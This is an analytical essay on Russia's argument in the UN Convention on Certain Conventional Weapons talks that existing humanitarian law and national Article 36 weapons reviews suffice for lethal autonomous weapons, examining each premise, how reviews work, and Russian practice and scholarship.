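# Russia's position that national weapons reviews are enough for autonomous weapons

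## What a weapons review is, and where states argue about it

Russia holds that the existing laws of war and each state's legal review of its own new weapons are enough to govern lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The Russian Federation's *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) calls a universal mandatory procedure for these reviews "superfluous". In a June paper on military artificial intelligence, the Russian Federation (2026) added that states have no duty to report their findings, though they may exchange good practice.

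Diplomats in United Nations talks use the term lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) for weapons that, once activated, identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. States have never agreed on an exact definition. To check these weapons, Russia relies on legal reviews, also known as Article 36 reviews after the provision of Additional Protocol I that requires them. Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions and forms a large part of international humanitarian law (IHL), the rules on how parties to an armed conflict may fight.

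### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would, "in some or all circumstances", break the protocol or any other rule of international law that binds them. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts any of these.

The fullest account of what this means in practice is *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (Lawand, 2006), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes and interprets IHL. Lawand traced the idea to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which a military commission adopted on the proposal of the Russian imperial government. The declaration banned small explosive projectiles, and its parties reserved the right to reach further understandings as science improved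 their armaments. Lawand found no other treaty reference to reviewing future weapons before Article 36.

For a state that makes its own weapons, the four terms in the article mean reviewing a weapon at the design stage, reviewing it again as engineers build and test prototypes, and in any case reaching a decision before the production contract. A state that buys abroad should finish its review before it signs, and it cannot simply adopt the opinion of the seller or another government. States start early partly to save money, since a weapon can take years to develop and then turn out to be unusable. "New" means new to the state. A missile that has been on the market for decades counts if the buyer has never owned one, and so does an old weapon after a modification that changes how it functions.

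The phrase "in some or all circumstances" covers both weapons that are always unlawful, such as poison, and weapons that are unlawful only in some uses. Most weapons are of the second kind, so the reviewer has to assess the weapon together with its normal or expected use by the armed forces. Lawand, following the ICRC's commentary on the protocol, noted that a state need not foresee every possible misuse, because soldiers can misuse almost anything. A favourable review therefore establishes that the weapon can be used lawfully under certain conditions, but not that any particular attack would be lawful.

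The vast majority of states are party to the protocol, according to the ICRC factsheet *Legal Review of New weapons*. Russia is one of them. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Türkiye has not joined, so Article 36 as a treaty rule binds neither, although both build armed drones. A state can still review weapons without being party to the treaty, as the United States does. The Pentagon set up a formal review procedure in 1974, three years before the protocol existed, and a US Navy instruction bars the service from acquiring or fielding any weapon that has not gone through legal review.

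It is less clear whether non-parties have a *legal* duty to do this. Lawand thought they arguably do, because a state that may not use unlawful weapons has to find out which weapons are unlawful. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017) goes further and treats Article 36 as only a written form of the existing customary duty to carry out obligations in good faith. If that is right, the United States and Turkey must conduct reviews even as non-parties. But a general duty of good faith is a weak basis for requiring something as specific as a review at each of four stages.

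Article 36 does not specify how to conduct a review, who should conduct it, what evidence the reviewer needs, or whether anyone else may see the result. Russia's position relies on these omissions. The ICRC interprets the article as requiring each party to have at least some standing review procedure. It also holds that other parties may ask what that procedure is, because Article 84 obliges states to send one another the laws and regulations they adopt to apply the protocol. But Lawand stated that a state has no obligation to publish or share its review findings.

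National practice varies. When Lawand wrote, six states had given the ICRC the documents that set up their review systems. Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden used committees, while Australia and the United States gave the job to a senior military lawyer who consults other experts. Most American review reports were unclassified and open to freedom of information requests. France and the United Kingdom told the ICRC that they conducted reviews under ministry instructions but did not share them. Later counts were also low. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) at one point knew of fewer than 20 states with a formal mechanism, and in 2016 Article 36, a British campaign group named after the provision, put the number below 30. Both figures are old and include only known mechanisms, and some states may review weapons without disclosing it.

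### How a review proceeds

Suppose a defence ministry wants to buy a loitering munition, a small armed aircraft that circles over an area until it finds something to strike. The reviewer first establishes what the weapon is for, what kinds of target it should hit, how it does damage, how accurate its targeting is, how often it fails, and how large an area it affects. Lawand recommended that doctors, engineers and environmental specialists take part as well as lawyers, and that the reviewer have the power to order further tests.

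The reviewer then begins the legal work by checking whether any treaty the state has joined, or any customary rule that binds every state, specifically bans the weapon or its ammunition. Existing rules ban poison, chemical and biological weapons, expanding bullets, blinding lasers and fragments that X-rays cannot detect, among others. Some bans, such as the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, bind only the states that accepted them, so reviewers in different states can reach different conclusions about the same weapon. No treaty bans a weapon simply because it is autonomous, so the munition passes this stage unless it carries a forbidden warhead. The rest of the review depends on general rules.

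One rule protects enemy soldiers by barring states from using weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. In practice, the reviewer weighs the harm against the military purpose, looking at the expected wounds, the likely death rate, and whether the weapon causes some disability or disfigurement specific to its design. An ordinary explosive charge rarely raises difficulty under this rule because military doctors know its effects well.

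The rule against indiscriminate weapons is usually the harder one for an autonomous system to meet. The user must be able to direct the weapon at a specific military objective and limit its effects as the law requires. The protocol forbids a weapon that fails either requirement, because it strikes soldiers and civilians without distinction. The reviewer also considers proportionality, the rule against attacks that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Commanders normally apply this rule in the field, case by case. The reviewer checks only whether the weapon is capable of meeting it in the situations for which the armed forces want the weapon.

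The reviewer must also consider the natural environment. Additional Protocol I prohibits a weapon if its user intends it to cause "widespread, long-term and severe" environmental damage, or if such damage is foreseeable. The file should therefore cover the type and extent of the damage, how long it would last and whether it is reversible. Where no treaty or customary rule settles the matter, Lawand says the reviewer should turn to the Martens clause, under which people in war remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". States disagree about the clause's legal effect.

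A reviewer can approve a weapon with limits on its use, which the armed forces then write into their rules of engagement or operating procedures, or can ask for design changes first. Lawand gives the example of a weapon with a very wide destructive radius, which may be lawful in open country but very difficult to use lawfully against a target among civilians. For the loitering munition, the limits might confine it to certain kinds of target, or to areas that civilians have left. Lawand argued that if the reviewer finds the weapon unlawful outright, the purchase should stop as a matter of law.

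### Why autonomy makes a review harder

A reviewer can measure an artillery shell's blast and scatter on a test range and leave the choice of target to whoever fires it. An autonomous weapon makes part of that choice after launch, based on what its sensors detect. Its ability to tell a military vehicle from a civilian one depends on its surroundings as well as its design, and can change with dust, snow, unfamiliar vehicles or enemy decoys. Test results from a desert range may therefore be a poor predictor of how the weapon will perform in a town in winter.

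If no person picks the individual target, the commander has to make some legal judgements earlier, before activation, based on what the weapon is likely to attack over the next minutes or hours. The quality of those judgements depends on how well the commander understands the system's behaviour, and much of that understanding has to come from the testing behind the review.

Machine learning also makes weapons reviews harder. The rule such a system uses to recognise a tank comes from training on many examples rather than from engineers' instructions, and a lawyer cannot check it by reading the code. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of scientists, said in Geneva in 2019 that functions based on machine learning are hard to review, as Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*.

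That leaves testing, which requires data. If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, a tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Showing fewer than one misidentification in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 faultless trials, and the result holds only for conditions like those of the trials. SIPRI noted that reviewers of autonomous weapons need complex procedures to test performance and judge the risk of losing control of the weapon, and that these take considerable money and technical resources. It concluded that states have a strong incentive to share information. The campaign group Article 36 also worried about staffing, because the review teams it knew of were small and consisted mostly of lawyers.

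Lawand's guide, which predates the present debate, calls for another review when a state modifies a weapon that has already passed one, and when new evidence appears about how a weapon performs. That rule seems clearly to cover an update to target-recognition software. But a ministry may update a drone's software every few weeks in wartime, while it may replace the barrel of a gun only once in its life, and Article 36 sets no threshold for how large a change must be to require a new review. The rule would be even harder to apply to a system that kept learning in the field, because its behaviour could change without anyone deciding to modify it.

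### The Geneva talks and the 2019 principles

States discuss all this under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2001, long before autonomy was on the agenda, its parties urged all states that did not yet review new weapons to begin. Informal talks on LAWS started in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) conducted the talks from 2017 to 2026. All CCW parties, including the United States and Türkiye, were members of the GGE. *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts*, from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), lists other states, international organisations, civil society and academics among those who could attend.

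The CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2022) wrote in its report that it "shall conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus". In practice, this rule allows one objecting state to stop a decision. The conferences the group reported to follow the same practice. In November 2026 the CCW's Review Conference failed to open treaty negotiations after Russia refused the word "negotiate", as Løvold reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

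States have agreed by consensus on one text of some standing. In 2018 the GGE agreed on ten "possible" guiding principles, and in 2019 it dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh, on the interaction between humans and machines. The CCW parties adopted all eleven that November and annexed them to their *Final report* (2019). Principle (e), on weapons reviews, repeats Article 36 almost word for word, with the same four stages and the same "some or all circumstances", and ties the duty to "States' obligations under international law". It does not address review methods or publication, and it contains nothing specific to autonomous weapons.

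In Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), Richard Moyes judged that principle (e) adds nothing useful. He also thought that because the principle refers to states' existing obligations, it does not imply that the full duty to review weapons is customary law, which would have mattered to states outside the protocol. Moyes saw more potential in principle (g), which calls on states to assess and reduce the risks of emerging technologies in any weapon, from design through deployment. Because principle (g) is not tied to a treaty, a state cannot reject it on the grounds that it never joined one.

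States agreed on principle (e) but disagreed about how much reviews can achieve on their own. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that many delegations in the 2019 sessions called reviews a valuable way to keep LAWS within the law. The European Union and the Netherlands wanted more transparency and sharing of good practice. Austria doubted that reviews alone would suffice, and objected that procedures each state runs at its own discretion do not build international standards.

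By 2022, states on each side of the disagreement had written rival drafts, which *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023) compares. Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed non-binding principles and good practices that each country would apply through its own national system, sharing its experience if it chose to. Argentina, Costa Rica, the Philippines and five other states proposed a new CCW protocol. Their draft has an article on weapons reviews and would require each party to report every year on its compliance, with the reports going to all the other parties.

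## Russia's argument, premise by premise

Russia backed neither draft. It has made its own case in papers to the GGE and the UN, and gradually added weapons reviews to it. Its working paper for the April 2018 GGE session, *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions*, contains nothing about Article 36, though a paper on definitions was not the obvious place to discuss reviews. But Russia already preferred national discretion. It argued in the paper that states "should rely on their own standards" in making automated weapons selective enough to comply with IHL, and it doubted that anyone could write criteria for how much human control is enough.

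In March 2019 Russia argued that existing law already limits autonomous weapons and needs no update, according to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019). It brought reviews into the argument in September 2021, when it called existing regulation sufficient, opposed both a treaty and a moratorium, and rejected a universal review mechanism, "especially one specifically designed for LAWS". According to Anand and Puscas, Russia's July 2022 paper tied Article 36 to Russian military documents and described how lawyers advise commanders and review draft combat documents. But lawyers who review a combat document are checking a planned operation rather than a weapon.

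By 2024 Russia was relying on the wording of Article 36. In its submission for the UN Secretary-General's report *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), Russia pointed out that the article does not prescribe a review method or require publication. It added that states already regulate reviews well at national level, and that it did not object to a voluntary exchange of good practice. In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Gerald Mako draws on Russia's working paper of March 2024 and describes reviews in Russia's scheme as the legal filter for a weapon during development and acquisition. Russia gave its fullest reason for leaving the method open in June 2026, when it wrote that this allows a flexible approach suited to each state's circumstances and technological capabilities.

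Russia's argument has three premises. The first is that IHL already covers autonomous weapons and needs no adaptation. The second is that Article 36 lets each state decide how to review weapons and what, if anything, to disclose. The third is that states already regulate their reviews well. The conclusion is that a common or public procedure is unnecessary.

### Existing law already covers autonomous weapons

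Russia reasons that IHL restricts weapons of every type. An attack with an autonomous weapon must not be indiscriminate or disproportionate, whoever plans it must take precautions to protect civilians, and the official who assigns the mission and orders the weapon's use is responsible for it. Russia wrote in its June 2026 paper that these requirements "apply to humans rather than to machines". On this view, a commander's duties stay the same when a machine selects its own targets, though what the commander has to know before launching it changes.

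Hardly anyone disputes that IHL applies. Moyes (2019) thought that repeating this "adds nothing", because states can take it for granted whenever they use weapons in armed conflict. States and experts disagree more about whether the rules are specific enough. SIPRI (2021) found that they still disagreed about how, and how far, existing IHL limits the development and use of these weapons. In a proposal described by Anand and Puscas, Chile and Mexico argued that the basic rules on force assume that a person makes value judgements when applying it.

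Suppose a commander launches a munition at noon to search a road for four hours, and a bus full of civilians arrives at three. Two governments can agree that proportionality applies fully and still disagree about whether the commander's noon assessment was good enough, or whether a four-hour search was lawful.

Russia has replied to this in two ways. According to Acheson's (2022) report from the July 2022 session, *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*, the Russian delegation said that nothing in IHL or the principles of humanity makes autonomous weapons so unusual that they need special restrictions. In 2026 Russia proposed that states work out a shared understanding of how existing law applies. The second reply is stronger, because unclear rules can call for interpretation as easily as for new law. But it does not show that national reviews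 are enough. The United Kingdom also considers existing IHL suitable, yet it proposed a non-binding manual of agreed good practice to help states apply it.

A later instalment of Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019) reports one delegation's argument that IHL had not been enough to deal with cluster munitions before a treaty banned them, and so was unlikely to be enough for LAWS. Russia could answer that cluster munitions had a long record of harm by then, and that a ban some states chose to accept does not prove the general law had failed. I think the analogy is a weaker objection than the four-hour search, which is a problem however good the weapon's record is.

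Russia also argues that autonomy can improve compliance, since machines do not panic or take revenge. Mako disputes this in an article in the Lieber Institute series, using evidence from Ukraine. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 there in 2025, and Russian operators with real-time control have deliberately attacked civilians. Those attacks show that better guidance protects civilians only if the people using it want to avoid harming them, but the attacks are poor evidence of how a fully autonomous weapon would behave.

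### Article 36 leaves the method to each state

Russia is largely right about the text of Article 36, and Lawand agreed that states need not publish their findings. But Russia went further in its 2024 submission, writing that states have no duty "to provide anyone with information on the subject". If "the subject" includes the review procedure, this conflicts with the ICRC's view that parties may ask one another what their procedures are. The 2026 wording avoids the conflict because it mentions only information on results.

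The larger problem is that the absence of a duty is not a reason against creating one. Article 36 sets out what its parties must do now, but they can agree to do more, as states have done for particular weapons in the CCW's protocols. In a 2016 briefing, the campaign group Article 36 argued that the CCW was developed partly because of concerns about how much weapons reviews can achieve.

Russia therefore needs a separate reason for leaving the gap open, and its papers contain two. The 2024 submission accepts the exchange of good practice only with regard for national security and trade secrets. Secrecy is a strong reason for withholding test data, because an enemy who read that a munition fails to recognise vehicles under a certain kind of netting could use that netting. Secrecy is a much weaker reason for withholding the procedure, such as which office signs the review, at what stages, and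 what kinds of change reopen it.

Russia's other reason, given in 2026, is flexibility. A state that imports a few dozen munitions cannot test them the way a large producer can. A single mandatory procedure might be too expensive for the importer or too lax to change anything for the producer. This is a fair objection to a detailed uniform procedure, but it has less force against a short list of questions that states must answer in every review, using whatever method they choose.

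### States already regulate their reviews well

This premise is about what states do in practice, and Russia has offered little evidence for it. In 2021 Russia vouched for its own nationwide system. In 2024 it made the same claim about states in general but gave no examples.

Few review systems are known to exist, which is evidence against the claim that states regulate reviews well. In its 2016 briefing, Article 36 also warned that states could interpret the law narrowly and reach different conclusions about the same technology. Russia could reply that the counts miss secret reviews, but outsiders cannot judge the quality of those reviews, so the reply would also remove the grounds for saying that states regulate them well.

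States that take weapons reviews seriously seem to think the reviews need more work. Argentina submitted a paper on strengthening review mechanisms, listed in *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous* (2018). Australia held expert meetings on the legal review of autonomous weapons and brought a paper about them to the GGE in August 2024, according to the UNODA document list. Anand and Puscas report that Britain, in proposing a manual, asked what a reviewer needs to know about an autonomous system and whether machine learning makes a second review necessary. Such basic questions suggest that national practice is not yet in good order.

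Russia's remedy is to bring more states into Additional Protocol I and have existing parties withdraw their reservations. That would usefully extend the duty to review weapons to states such as the United States and Türkiye. It would not address parties that already have this duty but have no known procedure for carrying it out.

One example from the talks shows how much a government can choose to disclose. Digital Watch reports that a delegation, evidently the American one since it cited Department of Defense rules, described the testing of a radar that traces enemy mortar fire to its source and can direct artillery there. The radar found targets quite well but had trouble telling mortar rounds from shells and sometimes gave false warnings. The delegation offered a link to the review and said the acquisition had also involved a legal review. Information about a radar is less sensitive than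 information about a new munition, and the delegation mostly described performance. But a legal reviewer would need to know about errors like these, and the delegation was willing to discuss them in front of other governments.

### A common procedure is unnecessary

If all three premises were true, they would show that states have no duty to adopt a common procedure and that doing so is not very urgent. To conclude that states *should not* adopt one, Russia also has to show that its disadvantages would outweigh its benefits.

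The best case for this comes from Russia's criticism of "responsible" use of military AI, an idea Western governments promote. In June 2026 the Russian Federation asked who decides, and by what criteria, whether a state's use of AI is responsible. It feared standards that leave the leading states free to act while restricting countries they consider undesirable. A similar worry applies to reviews. If the states with the best test ranges and the most data wrote the common procedure, they could pass their own weapons easily and cast doubt on everyone else's. That is a good reason for Russia to want to help draft the procedure, and the GGE's consensus rule would have given it both that opportunity and a veto.

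Outsiders cannot check an unpublished review. A neighbouring state that wants to know whether a munition can tell a tank from a tractor has to take the owner's word for it. Russia accepts part of this point. Its 2025 submission on military AI, which does not mention Article 36, said that exchanging information on national measures would strengthen confidence and transparency. But rivals, who most need reassurance, are likely to share the least information voluntarily. Acheson reports that Chile and Mexico made a related complaint in 2022, saying that national measures alone produce a fragmented approach.

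Russia's position is also in tension with itself. In its June 2026 paper, Russia said that states need a "unified and clear understanding" of how they implement existing law in practice before they can fulfil their obligations. Weapons reviews are one of the main ways a state puts IHL into practice. If states need a common understanding of how to apply distinction to AI, their reviewers should probably ask at least some of the same questions.

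Much of what other states have proposed is milder than the universal mandatory mechanism Russia rejects. Anand and Puscas report that the eight states behind the draft protocol wanted transparency about national review processes but only voluntary sharing of good practice. France and Germany also encouraged states to exchange information. The advocacy group Article 36 and a Harvard Law School clinic looked at how other fields are regulated and made more ambitious suggestions, including publishing some results or procedures, bringing in experts from several disciplines, and giving independent bodies a part in enforcement.

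The same campaign group agreed with Russia on one point. It wanted states to improve reviews for *all* weapons and to keep that work separate from the talks on LAWS. Its reason was the opposite of Russia's. It feared that better reviews would become a substitute for international rules, and it thought the decision whether to hand the use of force to machines was too important to leave to a ministry's weapons reviewers.

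### Russia's definition of LAWS and its view of human control

Two other Russian positions make a common procedure look less necessary. One is a narrow definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems. In 2024 Russia defined such a system as a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carries out combat and support missions without any operator involvement. It gave the same definition in 2022 and said then that the definition did not cover unmanned aerial vehicles or existing highly automated systems. The Defence Ministry's working definition in the 2018 paper also excluded munitions, but it included machines under an operator's remote control, so the later definition is narrower.

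If LAWS do not yet exist, as Russia said in 2018, a special review procedure would have nothing to review. But the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as already in use against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians, and warns that these limits are loosening. Russia is not entirely consistent either. In 2024 it called it "common knowledge" that LAWS can outperform a human operator, which nobody could have observed if LAWS do not yet exist. Presumably it was extrapolating from the automated systems it excludes from its definition of LAWS.

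Article 36 covers every new weapon, whatever its degree of autonomy, so a drone that Russia does not count as a LAWS still needs a review. Russia's definition would exempt the drone only from rules written specifically for LAWS.

Russia's other supporting position is that people must keep control of these weapons, and that each state should choose how. It lists many acceptable methods, including limits on targets, area and duration, a way to switch the weapon off, realistic testing, trained operators, and checks on production. Several of these also appear in a 2022 paper by 23 delegations that wanted new international limits, so the two sides disagree less about what control might consist of than about whether states should have an obligation to one another to maintain it. Russia's version is looser in one respect, because it would let either a human operator or an "upper-level control system"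 intervene, and the latter might be another machine.

This matters for reviews because a reviewer has to decide whether the armed forces can control a weapon well enough to use it lawfully. Without a shared idea of adequate control, a common procedure would have little to test. Russia has also objected to the terms such a test would use. In 2025 it wrote that "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" have no general relation to law, although the same document puts increased reliability first among the methods of control. Yet in 2021 it had written that limits on a weapon's tasks and targets could make the weapon more predictable and so promote compliance with IHL. Russia can correctly say that a useful engineering property is not a legal obligation, but a reviewer who must decide whether a weapon can be aimed at a specific military target still needs evidence of its reliability.

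### A loitering munition gets new software

An army might adopt a loitering munition after a review approves it for attacks on tanks in areas with light civilian traffic. A year later, after the enemy has learned to camouflage its tanks, the manufacturer might retrain the recognition software to find them.

An invented example shows how a software update can go wrong. The search area contains 10 tanks and 50 civilian vehicles. The old software recognises 80 per cent of the tanks and mistakes 2 per cent of the civilian vehicles for tanks, so on average it marks 8 tanks and 1 civilian vehicle as targets. The new software recognises 95 per cent of the tanks but mistakes 8 per cent of the civilian vehicles for tanks, so on average it marks 9.5 tanks and 4 civilian vehicles. The manufacturer can truthfully report that the update finds more tanks, but the civilian share of the marked targets has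 risen from about 11 per cent, the figure on which the original approval rested, to about 30 per cent.

Under Russia's definition, this loitering munition is not a LAWS because it is ordnance, and arguably also an unmanned aerial vehicle. But the chair's questions for the GGE's March 2019 session, reproduced by Digital Watch, included loitering weapons among existing weapons that can have autonomous functions. Article 36 applies to the munition whether or not it counts as a LAWS.

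| Question | What Article 36 requires | What a common standard could add | What Russia would leave to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the update need a new review? | A review if the change makes the weapon "new", with no threshold given | Fixed triggers, such as retraining or a new type of target | Deciding whether the change is large enough |
| What evidence does the reviewer need? | Enough to determine whether use would be unlawful | Minimum tests, including tests on civilian vehicles | The choice of tests and the acceptable error rate |
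| Do the old limits on use still hold? | A fresh judgement on "some or all circumstances", if there is a new review | A duty to revisit the limits when error rates rise | The form of human control, including limits on area and time |
| Who learns the result? | Nobody outside the state | A notice that a review took place, or a summary without test data | Any disclosure, through voluntary exchange |

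The triggers in the table resemble procedures suggested by Article 36 and the Harvard clinic, which would keep a weapon under continuing review and reopen the case when new evidence of harm appears. Russia itself recommends much of the testing. Its 2024 submission calls for comprehensive tests in realistic conditions at every stage of a weapon's life, and for defined criteria for readiness. A ministry that followed this advice would probably notice the extra mistakes before fielding the update. The submission leaves open whether a bad test result has to go back to the lawyers.

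Russia could fairly object that reviews are too slow for wartime. If the enemy changes its camouflage every few weeks and each review takes two months, the army will be stuck with old software, which may be more dangerous than an unreviewed update. A common standard could deal with most of this problem by sorting updates according to risk, with a quick test for small corrections and a full review for retraining that changes what the munition will attack. But the ministry would still have to classify each update. If it chose the wrong category, other governments would have no way of knowing until the munition began to hit civilian cars, and even then they would struggle to tell a software fault from a bad order.

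## What is known of Russia's own reviews

Russia's own practice is a test of its premise that states already regulate reviews well. In one paragraph of an eighteen-paragraph paper, Russia told the GGE in September 2021 that it fully complies with Article 36. It said it has "a nationwide system" which, under existing laws and regulations, allows "appropriate monitoring of compliance" with the article. Russia did not name the body that reviews weapons, the order or regulation that body works under, or the stage at which it becomes involved. "Monitoring" could mean that one office reviews every new weapon, or that several agencies check their own purchases and someone supervises them.

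Russia's later papers add little. Its 2024 submission gave no details of its weapons review system. In its 2025 submission on military AI, Russia wrote that "federal and departmental legal instruments" contain the IHL rules its forces follow, and that administrative documents and training programmes deal with IHL issues raised by new types of weapons. Russia did not mention Article 36 there, but it wrote that its legislation "fully provides for" the 2019 guiding principles, which include principle (e) on weapons reviews. Russia has therefore claimed, in effect, that its legislation provides for reviews, without citing a statute.

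The July 2022 paper came closest to describing a procedure by mentioning lawyers who check combat documents. In June 2026 Russia called Article 36 "of particular significance" but again did not describe its own practice.

None of the papers from 2021, 2024, 2025 and 2026 cites a published review of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. The Defence Ministry could still be reviewing every weapon carefully under a classified order, which would meet Russia's obligation under Article 36. It is not unusual for a state to withhold its results. France and the United Kingdom did so too, but they told the ICRC that ministry instructions governed their reviews.

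Outsiders do not know which Russian office reviews weapons or at what stage it must approve them, so they cannot confirm or refute Russia's statement about its system. The statement therefore adds very little support to the general claim that national reviews are enough.

### The manual and the 2022 concept

Russia has disclosed more about how its troops should use weapons than about how it reviews them. *Situation with regard to Compliance with the Norms and Principles* (2024), a Russian paper for the CCW's annual meeting, states that the country's forces have followed their Manual on International Humanitarian Law since the start of what Russia calls the special military operation in Ukraine. It gives the example of anti-personnel mines, for which the manual sets basic requirements in line with the CCW's mines protocol. It also states that personnel learn the rules during scheduled exercises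 and that commanders monitor compliance.

All of this applies to soldiers who already have the weapon. A manual can support a review by passing on to troops any limits the reviewer sets, but instructions on laying mines don't show who decided that a new mine was lawful to buy.

The other main document is the Defence Ministry's 2022 concept on developing and using weapons systems with AI. Russia submitted it to the GGE in March 2023, and UNODA lists only one Russian working paper for that year's sessions. Russia is evidently willing to publish some military policy on AI. Gerald Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, describes the concept as internal guidelines on human accountability for AI-enabled platforms, and says that Russia's national AI strategy to 2030 reinforces the same framework. *Russian military debates AI development and use* (Bendett, 2023) reports that the ministry's guiding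 approach to research on uncrewed systems keeps a human in the loop.

A reviewer would need to know whether an operator confirms each target, since a drone's lawfulness may depend on it. But a policy on who is accountable doesn't specify the tests a weapon must pass or who can reject it. Mako reports Russia's statement that it conducts reviews under established national procedures, but he doesn't describe them.

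Mako also points to Russian criminal law, which punishes breaches of IHL. Lisauskaite's 2024 article on Russia's weapons treaties, *Международные договоры Российской Федерации об ограничении или запрещении средств ведения военных действий*, treats them as a guide to interpreting the war crimes provision in Article 356(1) of the Criminal Code. Prosecution might deter the unlawful use of a weapon, but it comes after the harm that a review should help prevent.

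Russia already has weapons that raise these questions. Defence Minister Andrey Belousov said in December 2025 that deliveries of unmanned systems with AI elements, automatic target acquisition and autonomous navigation had begun that year, according to TASS's *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention* (2025). "Automatic target acquisition" might mean that the drone stays locked on a vehicle its operator has chosen, or that it finds the vehicle itself. The second function needs much more testing to check that the drone doesn't mistake civilian traffic for targets. The Kremlin has also announced plans for wide use of AI, including in air defence, under the state arms programme for 2027–2036, according to TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems*.

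The ministry also modifies weapons in response to combat. Vasily Yelistratov, the head of the ministry's AI department, said in TASS's *Russia uses Ukraine combat experience to improve weapon systems* (2022) that information from Ukraine was making weapons "more efficient and smarter". A legal reviewer could use the same information to learn how a weapon behaves outside the test range. Russia hasn't explained in its UN papers on military AI whether reviewers receive this information, or what kind of change to a weapon would lead it to reopen a review.

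### What Russian lawyers make of Article 36

Russian legal scholars have been more critical of Article 36 than their government has. One is Ivan Kotlyarov, a professor at the Interior Ministry's university in Moscow. In *Международное гуманитарное право о новых видах оружия* ("International humanitarian law on new types of weapons"), an article written after February 2007, he argued that the requirement becomes a mere declaration without an agreed procedure. He had earlier complained that Article 36 doesn't identify the body that should do the work or the steps that should follow its assessment. He also doubted that a state seeking a secret new weapon would voluntarily check whether it was lawful.

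Kotlyarov proposed almost the opposite of Russia's present position. He wanted states to be obliged to ban any weapon that independent experts found unlawful, and he thought the problem would persist until states agreed to change the legal content of Article 36.

Kotlyarov's reading would, however, make reviews rarer in one respect. He argued that extending the duty to weapons modernised after their first review formally contradicts the text, which mentions only new ones. Under his reading, an army could retrain the target-recognition software of an approved drone without another review. Lawand's guide says the duty does cover modernised weapons. Russia's UN papers do not show which reading its reviewers follow. For AI-enabled weapons, that choice may matter more than the quality of the first review.

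Ivanov and Korzhenyak, who wrote *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Law* (2021) with Lapikhina, are closer to the government. Both work at the foreign ministry's university, and Lapikhina was a counsellor in the ministry's Legal Department. A Moscow journal accepted the article six weeks before Russia told the GGE about its nationwide system. The three defend most of the official position, including the views that IHL is sufficient and that each state may choose its own methods of human control.

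They have much less confidence in weapons reviews. They say Article 36 offers "extremely limited opportunities" to prevent the creation of new weapons, and that there is no generally accepted practice in the field. They say research and development "are not subject to control and verification" because states keep them strictly confidential. They also argue that acquiring an apparently indiscriminate weapon is only preparation for a violation, not a violation in itself. If so, a negative review might have no legal effect until someone fired the weapon, whereas Lawand thought a negative review should stop the purchase.

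The article is scholarship, and one civil servant's name on it doesn't make it ministry policy. Still, the article is hard to reconcile with Russia's later claim that states regulate their reviews well.

Stanislav Korostelev, who taught law in St Petersburg, proposed a method for reviewers in *About Peculiarities of Legal Regime of “New” Means and Methods of Warfare* (2015). They would compare a new weapon's expected effects with those of familiar weapons, and treat it as legally "new" until battlefield data allowed a proper comparison. To judge unnecessary suffering, he cited medical criteria from work organised by the ICRC, such as a death rate above 25 per cent in the field or 5 per cent in hospital.

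These criteria wouldn't help much with an autonomous drone, whose explosive charge may be ordinary and whose main risk is choosing the wrong target. Relying on battlefield data also postpones part of the assessment until people have been hurt, while Article 36 calls for a decision during development or acquisition. But the idea that a weapon remains legally new for some time after it enters service suits software that changes often. None of these scholars describes a Russian procedure when discussing Article 36.

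Vadim Kozyulin, of the foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, leaves a similar gap in his April 2026 slides, *Военный искусственный интеллект* ("Military artificial intelligence"). He lists a Pentagon directive among measures to regulate military AI but no Russian rule. The slides are weak evidence, since he may have left things out. But in his conclusions, he treats whether existing law is sufficient as a question that states still have to answer.

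### The fact-finding commission

If a state won't describe its reviews, outsiders might still learn something by investigating how it uses its weapons. Article 90 of Additional Protocol I provides for an international fact-finding commission to enquire into alleged grave breaches and other serious violations. A state can agree in advance to any enquiry requested by another state that has done the same. The Soviet Union did so in 1989, and Russia withdrew that agreement in 2019.

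The withdrawal has limited bearing on weapons reviews because the commission investigates particular allegations and cannot audit a ministry's procurement files. It also keeps its findings private unless all parties to the conflict ask it to publish them. But when investigating a strike, it can examine whether the weapon malfunctioned and what its operators knew about its faults. Since 2019 it has needed Russia's consent for each enquiry into Russian conduct.

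Russia was within its rights to withdraw its declaration under Article 90, because the declaration is optional, and most of the protocol's duties, including Article 36, still bind it. The decision fits poorly with the remedy Russia proposed in 2021, that other states withdraw their reservations to the same protocol. A declaration under Article 90 isn't a reservation, so the two positions don't formally contradict each other, but Russia was asking others to accept more of the protocol two years after reducing its own commitments.

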